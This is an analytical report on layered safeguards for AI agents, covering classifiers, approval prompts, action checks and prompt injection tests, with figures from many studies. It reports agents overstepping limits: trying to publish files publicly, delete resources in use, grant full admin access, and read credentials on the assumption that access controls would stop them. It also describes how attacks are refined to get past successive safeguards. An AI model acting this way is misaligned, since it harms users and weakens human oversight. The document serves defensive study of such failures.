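The main argument for combining safeguards is that several mediocre ones could together make a good one. Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of harmful actions, another misses 20%, and either can block an action. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful actions get past both. Adding a third independent safeguard with a 10% miss rate would reduce this to 0.2%.

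Without independence, the calculation for safeguards A and B is

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate on the actions that A missed).

If safeguard B misses everything that safeguard A misses, B adds nothing. In the example with two safeguards, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

Adding safeguards raises the overall false alarm rate, because a harmless call has to get past all of them. If three safeguards have independent false alarm rates of 0.4%, 1% and 2%, together they block 1 − (0.996 × 0.99 × 0.98), or about 3.4%, of harmless calls, which is almost exactly the sum of the three rates.

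Long runs make this worse. Auto mode's classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% in March. At that rate, a run of 500 harmless calls would have two false blocks on average and about an 86.5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because a classifier that blocks a legitimate command may also block the agent's next attempt at it. The errors would then affect fewer runs but disrupt each one more.

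Anthropic reports that since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, have included a block. This figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it can't show that the classifier does useful work or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic presents it as evidence of both.

A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking an action only when two safeguards both flag it. Auto mode's two stages work this way. However, a harmful action then gets through if either stage misses it.

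### Were the misses independent?

The tester study can be used to check for independence. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked, and the other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person missed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

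If people and the classifier missed commands independently, about 100 commands would have got past both (1,053 × 0.110 × 0.864). In fact, 110 did. People blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If each command were a separate case, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If many testers received the same few, one or two difficult commands could explain much of the overlap.

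The overlap only partly explains why people added so little. They approved most dangerous commands of any kind, so even if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 of its 116 misses. A strong second safeguard can do much better. In the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, the chat model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed.

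The value of a safeguard also depends on what is already in place. For a company that relied on approval prompts, adding the classifier would have cut misses from 910 to 110. For a company that already had the classifier, adding the prompts would have cut misses only from 116 to 110, and someone would have had to read every prompt. The actual reduction may be even smaller, because the testers did not know a classifier's verdict, and people who know that software has already checked a command may look at it less closely.

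A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs also shows that a safeguard's measured benefit depends on how many attacks are left for it to catch. Each model faced 720 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions, a reduction of about 70%. Against three Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, apparently 2 of 2,160 attempts, and none succeeded with it. That difference is too small to show that auto mode helped. The comparison between companies may also be out of date, since OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

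### Why safeguards fail together

Safeguards that run on the same model may misread a request in the same way. But the overlap between people and the classifier suggests that safeguards can make the same mistakes even when they don't use the same model. Some dangerous commands may look harmless to anyone who sees only the command.

In such cases, adding a second classifier helps less than giving the first one more information, because two classifiers that lack the same facts can't reliably tell safe actions from harmful ones, however different their models are. After Apollo Research's attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings. Its input now includes whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, because the same upload can be routine work or a leak. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also receives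 a list of what would be lost.

A single setting can also weaken several safeguards at once. In Claude Code, permission rules run before the classifier, so a rule that allows every Python command would let anything written in Python skip the classifier. Anthropic reports that 43% of users had rules like this for programs such as Python, which in practice allow almost any action, and that another 5% allowed every shell command. Auto mode now ignores these broad rules.

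The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), discusses a similar problem with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant whose settings are permissive by default. The framework recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, which would limit the damage from one bad configuration. It also advises companies to test the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

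Attackers can increase the overlap by choosing attacks that get past one safeguard and then refining them against the next. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks does not reflect this. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, note that prompt injection filters trained on past attacks may not detect new ones.

A safeguard may also make the rest of the system less careful. In one GAP run, Claude tried to read credentials after reasoning that access controls could decide whether to allow it. People may become less careful too. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has worked well in the past.

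Deference is a greater danger with weak safeguards. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 2% of risky tasks and a classifier misses 11% of those attempts, so harm occurs in 0.22% of the tasks. If the agent made twice as many attempts because the classifier was there, the rate would be 0.44%, still far below 2%. The agent would have to make about nine times as many attempts before the classifier increased harm overall. For an approval prompt that misses 86% of attempts, an increase of about 16% would be enough. A single GAP run can't show how often deference happens.

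### ChatGPT agent in 2025

OpenAI published a layered design when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code and use connected accounts. The table lists the main layers.

| Layer | Job |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful tasks and ignore planted instructions |
| Monitors and filters | Detect prompt injections, with quick updates when OpenAI learns of new attacks |
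| User confirmations | Let the user check an action, such as a purchase, before the agent completes it |
| Watch Mode | Pauses the agent on sensitive websites if the user stops paying attention |
| Network limits | Restrict the agent's command line to downloading images and certain datasets |
| No memory | Removes stored information that an attacker might steal |
| Website blocks and enforcement | Keep the agent off some harmful sites and let OpenAI act against abusive users |

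The number of layers depends on the danger. OpenAI's summary lists six defences against planted instructions but only two against the agent's own mistakes, confirmations and Watch Mode. Both need the user's attention, so a careless user weakens both at once. OpenAI also lists Watch Mode as a defence against harmful requests from the user. It seems weak here because the person watching is the one who wants the harm, though it may slow down large-scale misuse.

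OpenAI tested some layers separately. The model ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or hostile instructions on synthetic text pages and 95% in a harder test with a visual browser. It resisted 78% of attacks that tried to extract data already in the conversation, compared with the 67% mentioned earlier for attacks that told it to fetch the data first. OpenAI states that these results cover only the model's behaviour, not the full set of defences, so they don't show how often attacks would get past all the defences combined.

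A rough calculation shows how much that rate could depend on the user. Suppose 33% of the attacks that fetch data get past the model, and the agent asks for confirmation 91% of the time, its average rate in OpenAI's tests. If the user always refused, about 3% of attacks would succeed. If the user approved 86% of them, as people did in the tester study, about 29% would succeed, and most of the benefit of asking would be lost. These figures come from different settings and the calculation leaves out the monitors and network limits, so neither result is an estimate for the real product.

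A layer can also become weaker from one version to the next. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for OpenAI's earlier agent Operator running on the o3 model. A company would therefore need to measure the combined protection of its safeguards again after changing the model.

### Claude Code in autumn 2026

Auto mode, which Anthropic began extending in October from Claude Code to most of its Claude apps, relies much less on the user. It combines layers described earlier. Permission rules settle the cases someone foresaw, a probe warns the agent about planted instructions, the classifier judges the remaining actions, and the user takes over after repeated blocks. Hard denies are rules that list actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

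Some of these layers depend on others. The classifier applies the hard denies, so if it fails to recognise an upload as a leak, the ban on leaks will not stop the upload. The probe only warns the agent, so it protects the user only if the agent heeds the warning or another layer blocks the action. By contrast, a fixed permission rule or a restricted credential works even when both the agent and the classifier are wrong.

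The main difference between auto mode and the ChatGPT agent design is that auto mode mostly uses the user as a fallback instead of a regular checkpoint. The tester data support this choice for routine commands, since approval prompts would have caught only 5% of the classifier's misses. The data don't show whether it also suits rare decisions where the user has information the classifier lacks.

### Assigning each requirement to a layer

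Companies also have to decide which safeguard should enforce each of their policies. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* proposes a method for turning general standards, such as the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, into specific controls. It has five steps:

1. Choose one requirement from a standard or company policy.
2. Rewrite it as seven items: ⟨actor, action, protected resource, condition, decision, evidence, owner⟩.
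3. Assess whether software could enforce it while the agent is running.
4. Assign it to the agent's design, to checks at runtime, to later audits, or to a combination of these. Refer unclear or high-impact decisions to a person.
5. Specify what record will show that the control worked, and who is responsible for it.

For example, one requirement could be that only authorised staff may receive salary data. The actor is the payroll assistant, the action is sending an email, and the protected resource is the salary data. The condition is that every recipient is on an approved list, and the decision is to deny the email if any recipient is not. The evidence could be a log entry, and the owner could be the head of payroll.

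In the third step, a requirement suits runtime enforcement if the harm must be stopped before it happens, the software can observe the relevant facts, and the rule is precise. Enforcing it should also need little human judgement and leave a clear record. A runtime check is more justified when mistakes are hard to undo. The paper applies these criteria to an agent that buys supplies for a company.

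| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | Restricted supplier directory by design, and a check before each order |
| A person approves purchases over €5,000 | High | Approval gate at runtime |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials by design, and authorisation at runtime |
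| Supplier rankings are fair and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Every change can be traced and replayed | Medium to high | Logging at runtime, and later review |

This method helps companies find requirements they have assigned to the wrong safeguard. For example, a rule that blocks "unfair" rankings would be hard to write, and an audit would come too late to stop an order to an unapproved supplier. The method also encourages companies to restrict an agent's tools first, because a supplier check is easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools.

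But a high score for enforceability does not mean the control will work well. Software can make sure that someone approves a €6,000 purchase, but it can't make sure that the person reads the request. An agent could also place two €3,000 orders, each below the limit, because the paper's approval rule covers one purchase at a time. The paper does recommend testing whether controls account for a run's history. It offers the method as a design aid and reports no test of it in a company.

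### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore's IMDA applies similar ideas in its framework for organisations, which the government launched in January. IMDA advises them to limit an agent's powers in advance, make people accountable, use technical controls throughout the system's life, and prepare users for their role. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, preferably enforced by software because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt.

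The May version added advice to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. This could reveal a reviewer who approves every request within a second, but a high approval rate, such as Claude Code's 97%, does not by itself show carelessness. A company would learn more by including some requests it knows should be rejected.

IMDA's case study of Dayos, a business software company, shows how a company might divide the work. Dayos scored its IT support requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether it could be reversed, and whether human oversight was practical.

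| Share of requests | Example | Agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolves the request with the user, subject to later audits |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem, but acts only with an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes | None |

The classification is also a safeguard that can fail. Dayos puts access requests in the automatic group because it considers every action in that group reversible. But someone who has read a confidential file still knows what it says after the company withdraws their access. The case study gives no error rates for any group.

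Khoo and colleagues, two of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, provide a more detailed method called the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. It lists risks that arise from an agent's components, the design of the whole system, and capabilities such as running code. A company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and applies controls to those that reach its thresholds. For a hypothetical research agent, this reduced 38 possible risks to 10, with 17 associated controls. For a coding agent under a stricter threshold, 25 of 48 risks remained.

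The company then assesses the residual risk, which is the danger that remains after the controls. Khoo and colleagues include dangers that arise when two capabilities interact, which could easily be missed if risks were listed separately. However, their examples use a minimum score for both impact and likelihood, so a company that followed these examples strictly could set aside a catastrophic risk because it was rare.

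Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency added to its guidelines on securing AI in October 2025. IMDA refers companies to the agency's draft for a way to trace how untrusted data could move through an agent system. This could help them find a single data source that affects several safeguards.

On 14 October, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The kit covers identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuing to monitor. It directs testers to examine the agent's actions throughout a task, not just its final output. A week earlier, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was strengthening its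 frameworks for more autonomous agents.

### Which layers failed in 2026?

In August, Anthropic described three incidents inside the company that auto mode had stopped. In each case, the agent chose a harmful action without any reported attack.

| Task or situation | What the agent attempted | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| An upload to an internal drive failed | Publishing the report on a public code-sharing site | Blocked the upload and asked the user what to do |
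| A long session on a large computing system | Ending processes across about 2,000 software units and deleting resources in use | Flagged the commands before they ran |
| A request for read-only access to billing | Granting full administrative control of a cloud account | Detected that the role exceeded the request |

In all three incidents, the agent's own judgement failed and the classifier detected the problem before any harm occurred. The design layer also seems to have been weak in the second incident. Anthropic states that the deletions would have shut down hundreds of processors running training jobs, so the agent's credentials apparently allowed them. Narrower credentials could have protected against this without relying on the classifier.

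These examples show that a classifier can catch serious mistakes, but not how often it does. Anthropic chose them to illustrate successful blocks, so they leave out harmful actions that no safeguard detected.

Several layers failed in the case of OpenAI's long-running internal model, described earlier. Neither its training nor the tests before deployment prevented the misbehaviour, which OpenAI detected by monitoring internal use. In the later replay, the new monitor missed the command to end every process, and the command was stopped by a timeout rather than a safeguard. Auto mode had blocked a similar action at Anthropic, but one case at each company isn't enough to show which system is more reliable.

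An agent can cause harm without getting past a technical barrier. When IMDA released its testing kit, its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that handled an online sale. AsiaOne reports that the agent gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. An agent that arranges sales may well need to send messages and share addresses, so checking its permissions for those actions would not have stopped it. A safeguard would have needed to check whether the seller had agreed to the visit.

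## Do these safeguards do better than guardrails on dialogue in direct tests?

Checks on actions did better than conversational guardrails in most direct tests, but the margin was sometimes close to zero. No published test appears to have compared the two completely and fairly. In some tests, the choice of model or a clear instruction made more difference than an added safeguard.

### What a fair comparison needs

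A company considering a new safeguard already has a trained model and usually a system prompt, so it needs to know how much the safeguard would add. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks in four conditions:

- with neither safeguard
- with a conversational guardrail alone
- with the added safeguard alone
- with both

Even the first condition includes the model's refusal training, which researchers can't remove from a commercial model. Most tests therefore compare an added safeguard with a safety prompt or a text filter.

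The test should measure harm done, useful work completed and false alarms. A false alarm doesn't always reduce the work completed. If a check wrongly blocks the payroll assistant's email to the HR director, the agent may still find an acceptable way to send it.

*CT0* (2026) shows that counting successful attacks is not enough, because two guards can look almost equally good on that measure but differ widely in how many harmless tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo tasks, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. Another guard cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 harmless tasks.

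Harm is also hard to count. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real tools such as a browser and a command line. In 35% to 49% of tasks, the agent failed before it reached the risky point, often because it could not navigate a website or log in. Counting those runs as safe would make less capable agents look safer. In about 6% to 15% of tasks, a language model used as a judge labelled the run safe even though software had found actual damage, such as a leaked document.

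One also cannot average the results of different tests. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) declined to calculate a combined score in *Beyond Task Success* for this reason. They cite work in which benchmark design choices changed measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

Many of the tests described earlier did not include a conversational guardrail for comparison. For example, Mou and colleagues report that their method cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average relative to unguarded agents, and Hossain and colleagues mainly compared NEXUS with other checks on plans.

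### A text check against an action check

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) come closest to measuring this directly in *RAIL Guard*. They wrote 400 scenarios involving financial transactions, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Four models ran each scenario with no guardrail, with a check on the agent's text, and with a check on the proposed tool call. In a fourth condition, the agent could also revise its plan after a block. The table gives the share of unsafe executions.

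| Model | No guardrail | Text check | Action check | Action check and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Average | 10.6% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 7.1% |

Verma and colleagues emphasise that the action check with revision produced a statistically significant 33% cut in unsafe executions, while the text check's effect was borderline. But a company choosing between the two checks needs to compare them directly, and the difference between 8.1% and 7.7% is not statistically significant (p = 0.744).

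The published percentages fit 250 risky and 150 harmless scenarios per model. If that split is right, the action check prevented only 4 more unsafe runs than the text check out of 1,000. The true gap could plausibly range from about 2 percentage points in favour of the text check to 3 in favour of the action check.

The results also differed by model, which the averages don't show. The text check worked much better for Claude, while the action check had the lower rate for the other three. Verma and colleagues explain Claude's result by saying that when it refused in text, it also tended not to make the call. Their text check could stop a tool call if the agent's text failed, so it was stronger than an ordinary chat filter, which only withholds the reply.

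Both checks had low false alarm rates, 2.0% for the text check and 2.2% for the action check. They also had little effect on task completion, which was about 70% to 71% in every condition according to the results section, though a figure caption gives 34% to 38%.

Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes the tool. They also did not run both checks together, although the results for Claude suggest that the text check might have caught actions the other check missed.

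### A safety prompt with and without blocking

The GAP benchmark did include all four combinations, because Cartagena and Teixeira tested each system prompt with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls. Blocking reduced leaks even when the prompt included safety instructions, but by less than with the neutral prompt.

This is probably the best evidence that the two kinds of safeguard work together, although the same rules both blocked and scored the calls. The reported results also do not show how much legitimate work the agents completed in each combination.

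### Written policies as instructions or as checks

Companies often already have a policy and must decide whether to put it in the agent's prompt or give it to a separate guard. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both options in simulated business systems. The policies included limits on amounts, restrictions on whose records an agent could open, and a requirement for two approvals. Every violation used a permitted tool, for example to transfer money above a $500 limit, so a list of banned tools would have caught none of them.

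The researchers trained the guard, a version of Qwen3-14B, over ten rounds. In each round, another model devised requests meant to get a forbidden call past the guard, and the researchers retrained the guard on examples that included its mistakes. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the results on 535 risky and 535 harmless episodes.

| Where the policy was | Risky episodes with a violation | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
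|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| In the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| In the trained guard only | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The prompt stopped most violations, and the guard stopped more. Episodes with violations fell from 79 with the prompt to 44 with the guard, a clear improvement. The difference in harmless episodes, 47 against 40, could easily be chance. The researchers built the risky set from calls that an agent without the policy had made, so the 98.5% does not show how often agents normally misbehave.

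The guard's advantage depended on training. Most untrained guards let through more violations than the prompt, up to 32.5% for one specialised model. The trained guard also had an easier test than it would face in a company, because the researchers used the same process to create the training and test cases. Shang and colleagues work for AWS, which built the guard.

The experiment did not include a test of the guard on an agent that also had the policy in its prompt. If the guard and such an agent missed violations independently, about 1.2% would get past both (0.148 × 0.082), but the cases that confuse the agent may confuse the guard too. The guard also judged a fixed list of calls, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would still finish its task after being blocked.

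*LEANGUARD* tested customer service agents with and without software that enforced the parts of their policy a tool could check. The agents had the policy in their instructions either way. Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records when the software was off, and none when it was on. A language model that judged whole episodes against the full policy flagged 9.7% of them without the software and 6.5% with it, when the agent received an explanation of each block. Task completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, but the change was not statistically clear.

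Some episodes were still flagged partly because the rules did not cover the whole policy. The judge was one of the five models tested and it graded its own episodes, so those percentages are approximate.

The same system interfered with harmless tasks far more under a stricter set-up. In a separate attack benchmark, it let agents read data but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. Completion did not fall on harmless tasks that required no changes. The drop therefore depended mostly on the permissions the researchers chose, which a company could set differently.

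Other direct comparisons favour action checks by a wider margin. Naik and colleagues found that checks on tool calls raised all six models' scores more than safety instructions did. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), attackers placed instructions in the tool descriptions an agent reads. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo's travel tasks, a safety prompt reduced attack success from 90% to 30%, and a check called Tool-Guard reduced it from 85% to 0%. Neither reduced the share of harmless tasks completed.

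The two starting rates should have been the same, since both came from an undefended agent. In a third comparison, the undefended rate was 60%. The percentages suggest a set of only about 20 tasks, so different outcomes in a few runs could explain such differences, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30% and zero.

### How far an instruction can go

The easiest conversational guardrail to add is a better system prompt. One such instruction roughly halved the risk score of NVIDIA's research agent AIRA, but it applied only to the step that writes the final report. The developers tested it on four attack goals, such as making the agent show a phishing link or the words "SYSTEM COMPROMISED".

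Each goal had 21 attacks, and the agent faced each one five times. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and could include half credit for partial success, so a 50% reduction does not necessarily mean that half as many attacks worked. For each of the four goals, at least one attack still succeeded completely. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* concludes that prompts alone give too little protection against a determined attacker. This seems right for an attacker who can keep trying, but the test did not include a tool-call safeguard, which might have done better.

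The same researchers had more success with conversational guardrails when the harm was in the text itself. They hid harmful requests in scientific research topics, 200 in each of 11 categories. Prompt rules and a small text filter together reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 24.0% to 3.7%. The researchers report little loss of completed work but give no figure. AIRA's tools could only search, so it could do harm mainly by writing something harmful, which text filters are built to detect.

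Instructions can also restrain agents that act, but the agents may then complete fewer tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a prompt that told agents to stop and ask before changing anything external or anything the user had not named. Across 115 tasks, the prompt cut GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted side effects from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its task completion fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. That is 15 fewer tasks with side effects and 19 more left unfinished. Some of those 19 tasks might have needed only an answer from the user. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus showed similar patterns.

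A safety instruction may do almost nothing to protect a weak model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, documents with a planted tool call. The most effective wording of the attack worked about 50% of the time without a safety instruction and 46% with one. Each condition had only 24 samples, so the test could have missed even a moderate benefit.

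Text filters have a different weakness. They look for malicious language, so they can miss a harmful step described as a technical requirement. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), attackers presented the harmful step as something the tool needed, such as reading a system's password file to configure itself. A filter based on Llama Guard reduced attacks only modestly for GPT-4o, and attacks on a Gemini model became more successful.

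### Good judgements, unchanged outcomes

An action check can score well on individual actions and still prevent little harm over a full task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measured both for agents that operate a computer. It did not test a conversational guardrail, so its results can only show how much an action check adds to an ordinary agent.

For the first part, people labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. A guardrail received the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and had to match the human label. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 79.9%. It labelled all 49 ordinary actions correctly, but only 50.0% of the 58 actions from tasks with hidden risks.

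For the second part, the researchers modified 40 standard computer tasks to make 45 in which the easiest route would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history that the agent should keep. The request is harmless and there is no attacker, so a filter on the request would have nothing to detect. The researchers used only tasks that the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete in their original form.

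| Outcome | No guardrail | With Gemini guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed with damage | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | Not applicable | 4.4% |

When the guardrail blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent could try twice more. This made one damaging run safe and stopped a second damaging run, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. Outcomes changed in only three of 45 tasks, so the true effect could be somewhat larger, or zero.

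The effect seems to be small mainly because the guardrail missed the same hidden risks as the agent. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest this explanation, and it fits the 50.0% accuracy on similar actions. It also means the 79.9% depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard actions in the test.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of test. Another guardrail, DeAction, reached 84% accuracy on its developers' benchmark but 58% on OSGuard, where it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. The OSGuard figures count an unsafe action as missed even if DeAction labelled it unrelated, which would also have blocked it.

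Even when a check detects the danger, the agent may still fail to complete its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but that agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that no current system reliably turns safe individual actions into safely completed tasks at scale.

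But blocking can sometimes increase the amount of useful work an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which small fixed rules stopped a forbidden database change that would have made the task impossible to complete correctly, so the agent could still succeed. Blocking helps in this way only if the task is still recoverable when the block occurs.

### When the model provides most of the protection

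The prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is the clearest example of a safeguard having few attacks left to stop. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with 10 attempts at each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

On average, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the three Claude models without auto mode, and none succeeded with it, so the models provided almost all the protection. Their resistance presumably came from training, which makes it more like refusal training than a check on tool calls. Codex's Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is still higher than the rate for the Claude models without auto mode.

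Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who refined them against the newer models or against auto mode might succeed more often, and a second safeguard would then have more attacks to stop. All the agents used the same browser connection, without the protections in either company's own browser products, so the rates don't describe the complete products.

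Anthropic published no figures for useful work or false alarms from this test, so the comparison cannot show what auto mode's extra protection cost.

### Harm in real sessions

Tests with planted attacks may not reflect ordinary use, so the comparison of live Claude Code sessions is useful. Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm (at least 7 on a severity scale from 0 to 10) that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level.

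Users chose their own mode, and their choice may be related to how dangerous their work was. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the sessions in which an agent could do serious damage would be concentrated in manual approval, and auto mode would look safer even if it made no difference. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode lets agents work alone for longer, which gives them more chances to do harm.

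The rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they could also differ because the safety systems flagged more sessions in one mode. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 24 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was equal. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

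In the tester study, people and the classifier judged the same commands, which avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode. But that study and the live data both compare a classifier with approval prompts, so neither shows whether a classifier does better than a guardrail on dialogue.

### The main comparisons

| What was compared | Result | Who ran it | Chief limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text check and action check | 8.1% and 7.7% unsafe executions | Verma and colleagues, who make the tool | No test of both together |
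| Safety prompt with and without blocking | Blocking cut leaks by a further 2 to 13 points | Cartagena and Teixeira, using Cartagena's software | The same rules blocked and scored the calls |
| Policy in the prompt and in a trained guard | 14.8% and 8.2% violations | Shang and colleagues at AWS, who built the guard | Similar training and test cases |
| Written policy with and without enforced rules | 6.5% and 9.7% of episodes flagged | The developers of *LEANGUARD* | A tested model judged its own episodes |
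| Safety prompt and Tool-Guard | Attack success fell from 90% to 30% and from 85% to 0% | The developers of Tool-Guard, in *Think Twice Before You Act* | Few tasks and an unstable starting rate |
| AIRA before and after a prompt change | Risk score fell by about 50% | NVIDIA and Lakera, on NVIDIA's own agent | Four attack goals, with no measure of usefulness |
| Computer agent with and without an action check | 33.3% and 37.8% of tasks completed with damage | Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | 45 tasks and no conversational guardrail |
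| Coding agents with and without an action check | 0% and 0.09% attack success for Claude, 5.83% and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | No measure of useful work or false alarms |
| Flagged sessions in auto mode and with manual approval | 2.4% and 6.3% with serious unrequested harm | Anthropic, on its own product | Users chose their own mode |
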